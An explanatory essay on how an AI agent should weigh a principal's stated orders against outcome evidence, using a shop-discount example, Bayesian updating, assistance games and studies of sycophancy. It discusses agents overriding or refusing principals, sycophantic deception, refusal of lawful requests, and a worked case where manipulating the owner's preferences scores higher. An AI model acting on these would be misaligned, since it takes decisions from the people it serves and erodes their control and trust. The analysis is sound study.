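# What an AI agent should do when its principal's stated wishes conflict with the principal's observed outcomes

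## What is the conflict, and what can an agent do about it?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as setting prices, booking travel or changing code, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. ("Operator" often means the same, but *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, uses the word only for those who build on the models.) Principals give instructions in order to get something, and sometimes an agent has good evidence that an instruction is getting them the opposite. What the agent should do then is a fairly new question in computer science but a very old one in medicine and moral philosophy, where the person with the unwelcome evidence has usually been a doctor or a friend.

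The owner of a small shop tells her agent that she wants higher profit. She has run a 20% discount on and off for some months, and now she orders the agent to make it permanent. The agent has the sales records. In a typical week without the discount, the shop sells 500 items at $10 each. Each item costs her $6, so she makes a profit of $2,000. In a week with the discount, the shop sells 750 items at $8 each, but she makes only $2 on each one, for a profit of $1,500. The discount loses her $500 a week, but it looks like a success from behind the counter because the shop is fuller and the takings are $1,000 higher.

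The order to keep the discount is her stated wish, and profit is her goal, or at least the only one she has mentioned. The sales records are outcome evidence, meaning what the agent has observed about how her choices have turned out for her.

The owner is invented, but agents already manage shops. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports on Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that the startup Andon Labs launched in April 2026 with an AI agent as manager.

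### What the agent can do

The agent has at least these options:

- Comply silently. It keeps the discount running and never mentions the $500.
- Comply and report. It keeps the discount running and sends her the figures.
- Ask first. It holds off until she answers a question, for instance whether she really meant "permanently".
- Propose a reversible trial. It suggests, say, four weeks with the discount and four without, after which she decides.
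- Decline. It tells her that it will not set the discount, and she can set it herself.
- Override. It acts against the order without her agreement, for instance by putting the price back to $10.

Most of these are forms of deference, which means leaving the final decision with the principal. An agent can defer and still argue hard. Declining is hard to classify. If the owner can change the prices herself, a refusal delays her by a few minutes, but if only the agent has access to the till software, a refusal has the same effect as an override.

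A shop that Anthropic ran in its own office suggests that silent compliance is a realistic worry. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI shopkeeper, Claudius, that handed out discounts indiscriminately and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic then added a second agent as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of these problems. The people pressing Claudius were customers, so this is not a case of an agent harming its principal by obeying her. But a model strongly inclined to please whoever is talking to it also seems unlikely to volunteer bad news about the owner's favourite idea.

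At the other end of the list, some researchers want agents that can disobey. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) discusses a robot that guides a person to a destination. When a command could lead to harm, the robot may propose another route, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command. How far it may go depends on how much autonomy it has. According to *Why This and Not That?* (2026), an agent that defers to its users may reinforce their blind spots, while an agent that acts on its own objectives may ignore how much users differ.

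The agent could also be dishonest at either end. It could tell the owner that the discount is working, because she would like to hear it, or exaggerate the loss to $900 so that she drops the discount. *Position* (2026) treats deception to win approval and deception to achieve good outcomes as mirror images, and rules out both as dishonest.

### Why her order and her results come apart

Which response is best depends on why she gave an order that loses her money.

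The owner may have misspoken, perhaps writing "permanently" when she meant "until the end of the month". Asking her first makes sense, since one message settles the matter and she loses nothing by answering. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a rulebook for the company's models that a new version replaced in October 2026, covered this case with the example of a user who forgets a "not". It directed the model to lean towards confirming before any potentially costly step. But if the owner has to confirm every price change, she might as well set the prices herself. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) describes a difficult trade-off in how much an assistant should find out before acting.

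She may have a false belief about what works. She sees a full shop and higher takings and concludes that profit is up. Asking what she meant would not help, because she meant exactly what she wrote. The agent should report the figures to her. If she distrusts them, a trial is better than a second report because she can see the result herself. An override would recover the $500 but not change her belief, and she would probably bring the discount back the first time she noticed an empty shop.

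She may be putting the near term first. Suppose the rent is due on Friday and her suppliers give her a month to pay. The discount brings in an extra $1,000 of cash a week now, and she pays for the additional stock later. If she has thought this through, the agent should comply and perhaps suggest an end date. But she may simply enjoy a busy shop today, while still wanting the profit she will miss in December. The agent then has more reason to press the point before complying. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) includes a prompt for generating test scenarios roughly like this second case, in which a person's immediate preference conflicts with their long-term goal, and the AI, though built to serve the goal, has incentives to satisfy the preference.

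Her goal may have changed. She said "profit" in the spring, but she has since decided to sell the shop and expects buyers to look at turnover. The discount now does what she wants, but the agent is still judging it by her old goal. The agent should comply and check what the new goal is, since stock and opening hours also depend on it. Changes like this are ordinary. *Agentic Web* (2025) notes that people often lack fully formed, stable preferences and work them out as they go, so an agent cannot just ask for a complete list of what someone values and by how much.

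Or the agent's records may leave something out. Some of the extra customers are regulars who come in every day because of the lower price, and she likes having them there. She would give up $800 a week to keep them. Weekly profit doesn't include that value, so the agent's model of what she values contains an error, called a misspecification. The agent should comply. Overriding her would harm her, and the agent might never find out, because its records would show profit rising by $500 a week.

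None of these causes, as described so far, gives the agent much reason to decline or override her instructions, but the reason gets stronger as the stakes rise. If she still holds a false belief after seeing the figures, and the losses are about to close the shop, the agent can at least avoid helping to close it by declining. If she types 90% instead of 9% and then boards a long flight, keeping the old price until she lands goes against her instruction but probably not against anything she decided.

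### Acting without knowing the cause

The agent sees the same loss of $500 a week whatever the cause, so it is hard to tell the causes apart by results alone. It has to act on a guess, and it can use probability theory to guess systematically. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the agent has narrowed the causes to two: she has a false belief about profit, or she values her regulars at $800 a week.

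A probability here is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It isn't a frequency, because there is one owner and one order, and she either has the false belief or she doesn't. If the agent gives the false belief a probability of 0.7, it is as confident that she has it as it would be of drawing a red ball from a bag in which seven out of ten balls are red. The explanation involving the regulars then has a probability of 0.3. The agent could base these starting numbers on what it has seen of other shops or on its past dealings with her.

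Updating means changing those numbers when new evidence comes in. Suppose the agent sends her the figures and she repeats the order. If she had only been wrong about profit, the figures would probably have changed her mind, so the agent gives a repeated order a probability of 0.2 in that case. If she cares about the regulars, she would very likely repeat it, so the agent gives it 0.9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating, multiplies each starting probability by the matching number and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The false belief gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the regulars get 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The total is 0.41, so the probability that she values the regulars rises from 0.30 to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. If the agent had never thought of the regulars, their starting probability would have been zero, and it would have stayed zero however often she repeated the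 order, because zero times anything is zero. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reports a related effect in a mathematical model, where a robot that doesn't account for some of the features a person cares about obeys that person less than it should.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If she has a false belief, dropping the discount gains her $500 a week compared with keeping it. If she values the regulars, dropping it gains her $500 but costs her $800, a net loss of $300. Before the agent reports, the expected value of dropping the discount is 0.7 × $500 − 0.3 × $300, a gain of $260 a week. After she has seen the figures and repeated the order, it is about 0.34 × $500 − 0.66 × $300, a loss of roughly $27 a week, so keeping the discount now has the higher expected value.

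This result depends heavily on the 0.2, however. If she skims her messages, even an owner who was merely wrong about profit might repeat the order half the time. The probability that the discount is for the regulars would then rise only to about 0.44, and dropping it would still look better by about $152 a week. A repeated order is strong evidence only if she took in the figures first.

### Two ways to read her order

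In all of that arithmetic, her order counts as evidence of what would serve her. She knows things about her own life that the agent doesn't, so the agent weighs her order along with the sales records. Milli and colleagues built their model on this idea. The human in the model knows what is valuable but sometimes gives a poor order, and the robot estimates the human's preferences from the orders and acts on the estimate. They contrast this with a "blindly obedient" robot, which carries out every order whatever it has learned.

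On the other reading, which treats the wish as authority, the order is a decision that binds the agent because the shop's prices are hers to set. The agent then has a reason to tell her about the $500, perhaps twice, but it may not change the price, whatever the expected values are.

The two readings often lead to the same behaviour. Both favour sending her the figures and allow the agent to query a typing error, which is weak evidence of what she wants and not something she decided. They differ when the agent has reported, she has repeated the order, and the sums still come out $152 a week in favour of dropping the discount. The agent then has a reason to override her if her wish is only evidence, because the sums outweigh it, but it keeps the discount if her wish has authority.

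Developers' documents draw on both. Anthropic wants Claude to attend to the "final goals" behind a request and to respect a user's right to decide matters within their own life and purview. In its example, a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns, but should attempt the fix the user's way. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the version of 29 October 2026, that models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new version that sets a limit on this. The model may help a user to reflect, but a forecast of where the user's thinking will end up does not count as the user's decision. An agent that correctly predicts that the owner will give up the discount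 by Christmas would still have to wait for her to do it.

Paternalism means overriding or steering someone's choice for that person's own sake. The question here is whether the owner's own good could ever justify taking the decision from her, and it arises in this form only because the loss is hers. If she paid for the discount by cutting her assistant's wages, the fact that the shop and the money are hers would do little to justify her choice, because the assistant never agreed to bear the cost. Anthropic distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests count although they give Claude no instructions. Barmann reports that the agent at Andon Market decided in August 2026 to fire a member of staff. The person who lost a job was an employee, and that harm raises different questions from an owner's choice to lose $500 a week.

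## What do outcomes show about what a person wants?

According to the sales records, the discount loses the shop owner $500 a week. Whether that makes it a mistake depends on what she wants, and the agent has four kinds of evidence about that: what she says (she wants profit), what she chooses (the discount), how she fares as a result (poorer, perhaps happier), and what she would endorse after seeing the results and thinking them over. When these disagree, it isn't obvious which of them the agent should use to correct the others.

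### When the evidence disagrees

Before the 2018 US midterm election, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). The median answer was about $100. The researchers randomly picked some of the users who asked for less than $102, paid them to deactivate, and compared them with the rest of those users, who carried on as usual.

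Leaving Facebook for four weeks freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent watching television alone or seeing family and friends. Their score on an index of subjective well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a small gain that would move someone from the middle of the group past three or four in every hundred others. Several weeks after they were free to return, they were using the Facebook app over a fifth less than the comparison group. They also asked for less money to leave again.

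The participants' choices showed that they valued Facebook highly, yet their well-being was slightly better without it. On reflection they accepted only partly that they were better off without it, since most of their use came back. The experiment doesn't prove that they had overvalued Facebook at first, because those who left also knew less about the news afterwards. Someone who accepts a slightly worse mood in order to follow politics on Facebook has made no error that a well-being index could reveal.

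### The same behaviour fits many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the agent can't work out what the owner wants by watching her alone, however long it watches.

A person can be modelled as a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person values it. The planner turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. The result is a policy, π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation, so p(R) = π. The agent sees π and wants to know R, but it doesn't know p either. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it is given.

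All of these explanations fit the owner's order to keep the discount:

- She wants profit and wrongly believes that the discount raises it.
- She values her regulars at $800 a week and is making no mistake.
- She values doing exactly what she does, so everything she does is perfectly rational.
- She wants nothing at all and keeps the discount out of habit.
- She dislikes both money and her regulars, and she always does the opposite of what would serve her.

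If she repeats the order after seeing the figures, the agent has to drop the first explanation or revise it, perhaps by supposing that she doesn't believe spreadsheets. The last three explanations are absurd, but they need no revision because each fits anything she does. The problem remains even if the agent already knows what she would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

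The earlier Bayes' rule calculation avoided this only by assuming how an owner who is merely wrong about profit would react to the figures. That assumption is about her planner and doesn't come from the sales records.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation that fits a person's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than a bare description of that behaviour. "She values doing exactly what she does" is that bare description plus a few lines of code. "She dislikes money and does everything backwards" is the sensible explanation with two minus signs added. The sensible explanation probably needs extra detail about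 how her biases work, because a true account of a person would have to include their oddities. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. The result about minus signs is proved, given a reasonable programming language, and it is damaging even without the conjecture, because a rule that can't separate a goal from its exact opposite is little use to an agent that has to act on one of them. The agent can't solve this by hedging, because an earlier theorem that the paper borrows shows that, whatever the agent does, it can't rule out a goal for which its loss is at least half of the worst loss possible.

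People read each other's goals all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is possible because people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. In their example, a poker player, Alice, holds a very strong hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want his money and be judging her chances of winning by her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and be judging her chances by his confidence. The same call fits both goals, though they are opposites. An observer who saw how she reached her decision could tell which goal she had, but only if they already knew what the steps in her reasoning meant.

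An AI model that has learned from human writing has presumably picked up many of these assumptions, and some researchers now rely on that. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that infers people's motives from what they do on a computer, for example that a student wants to learn a subject but has too many commitments to make time for it. Raters scored its inferences much higher for depth than an existing method's (1.17 against −0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3), but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). In a second test with 12 people, actions based on the inferred motives scored better at meeting underlying needs and no worse for immediate usefulness. This suggests that the assumptions can work well enough to be helpful, but a rating shows only that a motive sounded right to the rater, and a false motive may sound right if it is flattering.

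### Economists on mistaken choices

Welfare economists long treated a person's choices as the measure of that person's good, which works only if the choices are consistent. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses experiments in which they weren't. In one, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it back, but others who chose between a mug and cash valued it at $3.12. In another, workers picking a free snack for delivery a week later were more likely to pick an unhealthy one in the late afternoon than just after lunch. An agent taking their orders would send more unhealthy snacks if it asked in the late afternoon, and it couldn't determine from the choices alone which time of day better reveals what the workers want.

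Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose ranking one option above another only if, roughly, the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a student always prefers a mug to $2 and always prefers $10 to the mug, but her choice between the mug and $5 depends on how the question is worded. The criterion ranks the mug above $2 and below $10, but doesn't rank it against $5. Under weak assumptions, the rankings never form a cycle, and no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling the person's choices.

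This approach gives no answer in the disputed cases. To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel would let the planner discard choices that a person made while unable to pay attention or process information properly. An agent could use this rule to set aside an order that the owner typed without reading the figures. But someone has to decide what counts as being unable to pay attention, and an agent biased toward dropping the discount could easily decide that the owner was. Bernheim later defended basing welfare on choice by arguing that the alternatives, inferring well-being from choices or measuring it directly, both have serious conceptual problems.

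Other economists go further and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention and information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They treat the result as what the person really prefers. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. One proposal they describe is close to what an AI agent might do. A doctor has an unconscious patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey about treatments. The doctor fits a statistical model of the patient's biases, sets the biases to zero, and chooses a treatment based on the preferences that remain.

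Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In their example, Joe's choice of dessert in a cafeteria depends on how prominently the cakes are displayed. Even if Joe had the intelligence of Einstein, a perfect memory and the self-control of Gandhi, it isn't clear why he would stop being swayed by the display, since better reasoning doesn't determine how much he should want cake. If he is still swayed, he has no consistent preference for purification to recover.

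They do allow that some mistakes are clear. When energy suppliers sell an identical product at different prices, someone who pays more than necessary has made a mistake, because the options have an objective order. The owner's belief about profit is similar, because the agent can use the sales records to show that it is false. Her pleasure in the company of a full shop is more like the cake example, and the agent has no comparable ground for correcting it.

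The dispute is still open. *The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner rational agent. It appeals to structural rationality, roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than to how the person reasons. But consistency alone doesn't determine how much the student values the mug, because the student could become consistent by valuing it at $3.12, $7.12 or any price in between.

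A person may also have no single set of values to find. Thoma (2020) notes that people's choices regularly fail to fit a single overall ranking. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in making the stronger claim that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so no utility function (a rule that scores every outcome on one scale) can represent them completely. An agent could keep several scores instead of one, but Spizzirri thinks this only postpones the problem, because the agent must still weigh the scores against each other to choose an action.

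If Berlin is right, an agent that reports exactly how much its principal values everything is making some of it up. The agent can still know a lot about what she wants, and Bernheim and Rangel's criterion allows for gaps in the ranking. A shop owner who can't put an exact price on her regulars' company may still be certain that she would give up $50 a week for it but would not give up the shop. The agent can act on those two preferences, and it has most reason to leave the decision to her when the sacrifice falls between them.

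### Approval and regret in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conflicts like these in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts in ways that don't fit their values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could lead to any of these.

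They rated each form as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, leaving a user's wrong statistic uncorrected is mild, and confirming a delusion is severe. For value judgements, occasionally asking for the model's opinion is mild, and systematically handing moral judgement over to it is severe. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, and outsourcing many decisions across different parts of life is severe. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. In a test, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

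Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. Personal subjects carried much more risk than technical ones. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

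In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This held for all three forms.

In about 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had acted against their own values. Typically, the user had sent a message drafted by Claude to a partner, former partner or relative. Some later expressed regret, writing "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." When such conversations were rated, they scored well below average. But where people seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, most went on believing it, and the rated conversations scored above average. People seem to approve less once they notice that something has gone wrong, and those with a false belief often don't notice.

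It is harder to say what all these people wanted. A thumbs up covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Regret is imperfect evidence too. Many of the messages ended in rejection or an argument, and a user might not have regretted the same message if it had worked. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed users who felt regret but never came back to say so. All of the conversations were with one company's models, and that company's models also did the rating. Between late 2024 and late 2025, disempowerment potential became more common among conversations that users rated, but the researchers can't tell whether the models changed, the users changed, or a different kind of user began leaving ratings.

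The high approval may also be partly sincere. Sharma and colleagues accept that some people want to hand decisions over, and they don't count deference to an AI as disempowering in itself. For example, an owner who tells her agent to set prices because she is tired of doing it has not lost control of her shop.

### Why training on approval favours the momentary wish

Developers train models partly on approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies and pick the better one. A preference model learns to predict their picks, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot towards replies that the preference model scores highly. Raters decide immediately, so if the shop owner were the rater, she would choose between "Done!" and "Done, but this is losing you $500 a week" months before she noticed the money was missing.

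This encourages sycophancy, which *Position* defines as unjustified agreement or endorsement. The effects that matter most to a person may take weeks to appear, and by then they are hard to trace to any one reply, so training relies on quick, plentiful signals instead. Usage-based pricing and user-retention targets also encourage sycophancy. *Position* cites studies from 2025 and 2026 in which models endorsed questionable framings far more often than humans did, people readily took personal advice from AI but their well-being did not improve, and sycophantic models made people more dependent and less inclined to help others. It proposes that developers offer an optional mode trained on delayed results, such as less regret and more progress towards the user's goals. That would probably reduce flattery, but the developer would still have to decide which results count as good, so the identification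 problem would remain.

It is less clear how strongly current training pushes this way. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts, with a model's help, to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used a preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches. If the preference model had favoured disempowering replies, their share of the selected replies would have risen as the batches grew, but it hardly moved in either direction. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It didn't favour disempowering replies as users did, but it didn't discourage them either.

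Models from different companies also behave very differently. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) ran 900 scripted sessions in March 2026 in which a distressed user asks for something that probably won't help, such as a designer bag to stop people looking down on them. All three models told the user in over 90% of sessions that what they asked for wouldn't fix the real problem. GPT 5.4 then helped with the request anyway in 91% of sessions, Grok 4.1 in 99%, and Claude 4.6 in none.

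Lee calls it capitulation when a model warns someone and then helps. For an adult who wants to buy a bag, this looks more like good service, because the model gives its honest opinion and leaves the decision to the buyer. The objection is stronger in the script where the user asks about appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery. Claude's record of never helping is not sycophancy, but it comes close to declining a lawful request because the model thinks it knows what the user really needs. Lee used only three scripts, with no real users, and did not test whether training on approval caused any of the differences.

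### When the agent changes what it measures

So far we have assumed that the owner's wants stay fixed while the agent tries to learn them. But an agent that talks to her every day can change her wants and then satisfy the new ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show how an agent might come to prefer this even if it has a good idea of what she originally wanted.

The shop illustrates their argument. Suppose the owner cares only about profit, has dropped the discount, and makes $2,000 a week. The agent could leave her alone, or it could send her photographs of packed shops and praise for every busy afternoon until she craves a crowd and brings the discount back. Her profit would then fall to $1,500 a week. The agent is 90% sure that she still cares only about profit and that the craving is just a product of its manipulation. But it gives a 10% chance that the craving is now what she truly wants,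 in which case a full shop is worth as much to her as $7,000 a week. The expected value of manipulating her is 0.1 × $7,000 + 0.9 × $1,500 = $2,050 a week, which is $50 more than the value of leaving her alone.

The agent gets this result because it can choose which craving to create. If it picks one that is easy to satisfy and not too harmful by her old standards, even a small chance that the new want is genuine can be enough to make creating it look worthwhile. Afterwards there will be strong apparent evidence that she wants the discount: she will ask for it, choose it, report that she is happy and, if the agent has changed her wants thoroughly enough, endorse it on reflection. Spizzirri describes a similar problem with consent. An assistant that people trust can get their approval for things they would have refused from a stranger. If it built that trust because trusting users are easier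 to assist, their approval is weaker evidence than it appears.

An agent can't avoid influencing its principal. Sending the shop owner her sales figures is meant to change what she does, and even a fair trial may change her tastes. People who left Facebook for four weeks used it less afterwards, perhaps because they discovered they were better off without it, or perhaps because they lost the habit. Similarly, four quiet weeks without the discount could leave the owner content with a quiet shop, either because she discovered she was better off or because she got used to it.

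Armstrong and Mindermann try to separate informing someone from manipulating them by judging the result against the person's original reward function. If the agent's action leads her to behave in ways that score badly by that function, it counts as manipulation. Under this test, the photographs are manipulation and the sales figures are acceptable. But the agent needs to know the original function to apply the test. The definition also has no neutral starting point, so an agent that merely fails to make her perfectly rational counts as having manipulated her. If she makes mistakes, an agent that maximises her reward function gains by taking control of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination. By its standard, the owner loses nothing if the agent takes over her decisions and makes them well.

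## Can an agent that infers goals serve its principal better than one that obeys?

An agent that overrules the shop owner for her own benefit has to know better than she does what benefits her, although much of what it knows about her comes from her orders. Researchers have proved that this is possible under some assumptions. They have also found conditions under which the agent does worse than if it had obeyed, and one of these closely fits the owner who keeps her discount for the regulars.

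### The assistance game

The proofs use a model called an assistance game, in which a human and a machine share one objective that only the human knows at the start. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, studied an early form of it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a more general game with these parts:

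- **States.** A state describes the world at one moment, such as the shop's prices, stock and customers. Both players can see it.
- **Actions.** The human has one set of possible actions and the robot has another. ("Robot" in this literature covers any autonomous system, including software.)
- **Transitions.** A rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and what both players do.
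- **Reward parameters, written θ.** These describe what the human cares about, for example how much weight she puts on profit and how much on her regulars. The human knows θ and the robot doesn't.
- **A shared reward.** A function takes the state, both actions and θ, and returns a number. This number is the score of both players.
- **Starting probabilities and a discount factor.** Both players know how likely each starting state and each θ is. The discount factor, which has nothing to do with the shop's discount, makes later rewards count for less.

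At each step the players see the state, act, and observe each other's actions. Because the robot's score is the human's score, the robot has a reason to work out θ from what the human does. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should want that person to have coffee, rather than want coffee for itself.

Fern and colleagues model the human as part of the environment. She has a goal and acts on it in some fixed way, and the assistant infers the goal from her actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model her as a player who can choose an action partly to teach the robot.

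In the paper's example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. If she does that here, a robot that starts with no idea of her tastes and assumes she is acting as she would alone learns only that she prefers paperclips. It guesses that the preference is fairly strong and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.02 less to her, but the robot's are worth about 4 more.

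An owner may also give an order mainly to show her agent what kind of shop it is running. For example, she may tell it to restock a slow-selling item even though she cares little about the item itself. An agent that judges each order only by that week's profit would count this one as a mistake.

Fern and colleagues also studied a restricted version in which the person ignores any help that doesn't suit her, so the assistant can't leave her worse off. She loses that protection if the assistant makes the final decision.

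### A robot that may refuse an order

Milli and colleagues analysed a game in which the human orders an action at each step and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Every action has features, such as its profit and the number of regulars it attracts. The reward is the sum of these features, each multiplied by its weight in θ.

The human is "noisily rational", which means that she usually orders what is best for her but sometimes slips:

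P(order a) ∝ exp(Q(a; θ) / β)

Here Q(a; θ) is the value of option a to someone with weights θ, and β sets how noisy her choices are. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled so that the probabilities of all her possible orders add up to 1. She almost always orders the best option when β is close to 0, and orders at random when β is very large. In between, she makes small mistakes more often than large ones.

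Suppose β is $500 for the shop. If the owner cares only about profit, keeping the discount is worth $1,500 a week to her and dropping it is worth $2,000, so the formula gives a 27% chance that she orders the agent to keep it. (With β at $100, the chance would be under 1%.) If she also values her regulars at $800 a week, keeping the discount is better by $300, and the chance that she orders it is 65%. The 27% and 65% replace the 0.2 and 0.9 assumed in the first calculation about her order.

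Suppose the agent starts out 70% sure that she cares only about profit. After one order to keep the discount, the probability that she values the regulars rises from 30% to 51%, but dropping the discount still looks better by about $94 a week, so the agent would disobey. If she repeats the order the next week, the probability rises to 71%, and the agent would obey because keeping the discount now looks better by about $69 a week.

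Milli and colleagues define a robot's *obedience* as the probability that it does what the human ordered, and its *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward its choices are expected to bring compared with carrying out the orders. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can do better than carrying out its orders only by sometimes disobeying them.

The best possible robot averages the possible values of θ, weighted by how probable it finds each one, and picks the best option for that average. Milli and colleagues prove that its advantage over an obedient robot is never negative, because carrying out the order is always one of its options and it does something else only if it expects that to be better. This guarantee holds if the robot's model of the human is correct, but a robot with a bad model also expects to do better whenever it disobeys.

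Their main theorem is that the best robot always obeys if, and only if, the human is perfectly rational. The "if" part holds because every order from a perfectly rational human is the best option under her true θ, so the robot can discard any θ under which one of her orders would have been a mistake. Her latest order is then best under every remaining θ, and therefore best on average, so the robot obeys.

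For the other direction, suppose the robot always obeys, so that its advantage is always zero. As orders accumulate, its estimate of θ converges to the true value, provided it didn't rule out that value at the start. A robot that knows θ can correct every mistake, so its advantage approaches the amount by which her orders fall short of the best option. Since the advantage is always zero, that amount must also be zero, which means she makes no mistakes.

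So blind obedience costs something whenever the human is fallible, and everyone is.

### Why obedience falls as the robot learns

Early on, the robot knows little about the human's preferences (θ) apart from what the latest order reveals, so it has little basis for disagreeing. After hundreds of orders, one more hardly changes its estimate, and it can recognise a mistaken order. Milli and colleagues prove that, as the estimate becomes accurate, the robot's obedience falls towards the share of orders that are already optimal. A more erratic human has more to gain from a disobedient robot in the long run, but the robot takes longer to learn her preferences because each of her orders is weaker evidence.

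Eventually, the robot carries out only the orders it would have chosen anyway. This is fine if the owner's wishes are evidence, because the robot has already learned what it could from her orders. But if her wishes have authority, the result is disturbing, because her decisions count for less as the robot gets to know her better.

The formula also assumes that the owner's errors are independent, so an error one week makes an error the next week no more likely. But an owner who wrongly thinks that the discount raises profit will give the same order every week, and an agent using the formula will treat each repetition as more evidence that she wants something other than profit. With the numbers above, after ten such orders it would be more than 99.9% sure that she values her regulars, even if she didn't know she had any. It would then obey her indefinitely, although it was allowed to disobey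 so that it could correct mistakes like this. Milli and colleagues accept that people aren't truly noisily rational and call for work on other models.

She may also be learning what the discount does while the agent is learning about her. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied an observer who watches someone improve with experience. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall against the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can do nearly as well as the learner by copying the learner's last choice. But no method is guaranteed to reveal how much the learner values each option, because for every method there is some learner on whom its errors never die away. The agent needs those values to weigh $500 of profit against the regulars. It can recover them if it also assumes that her choices follow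 the noisily rational formula and that her own estimates become accurate. Without those assumptions, the agent is guaranteed to do nearly as well as she does only by imitating her, and that guarantee doesn't justify overruling her.

### When the model leaves something out

So far the robot has had the right list of features the human might care about and has only had to learn their weights. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with the wrong list.

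A robot whose list of features was too short obeyed too little. Its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning that the human would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot, an outcome called "rebellion regret". A robot with superfluous features on its list obeyed more than one with the correct list, but it still reached the full advantage eventually because it could learn that the extra features had no weight.

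The asymmetry arises because the agent obeys an order only if some weighting of the features in its model makes that order the best option. Suppose the owner can charge full price for a profit of $2,000 a week, give 10% off for $1,800, or give 20% off for $1,500. She orders 10% off, as a compromise between her income and her regulars. If profit is the only feature in the agent's model, no weight makes 10% off the best option, because a positive weight favours full price and a negative weight favours 20% off. The agent therefore never obeys this order, however often she repeats it. If the model also includes the number of regulars, the order makes sense. Each added feature gives the agent another way to explain a strange order, which is why Milli and colleagues advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

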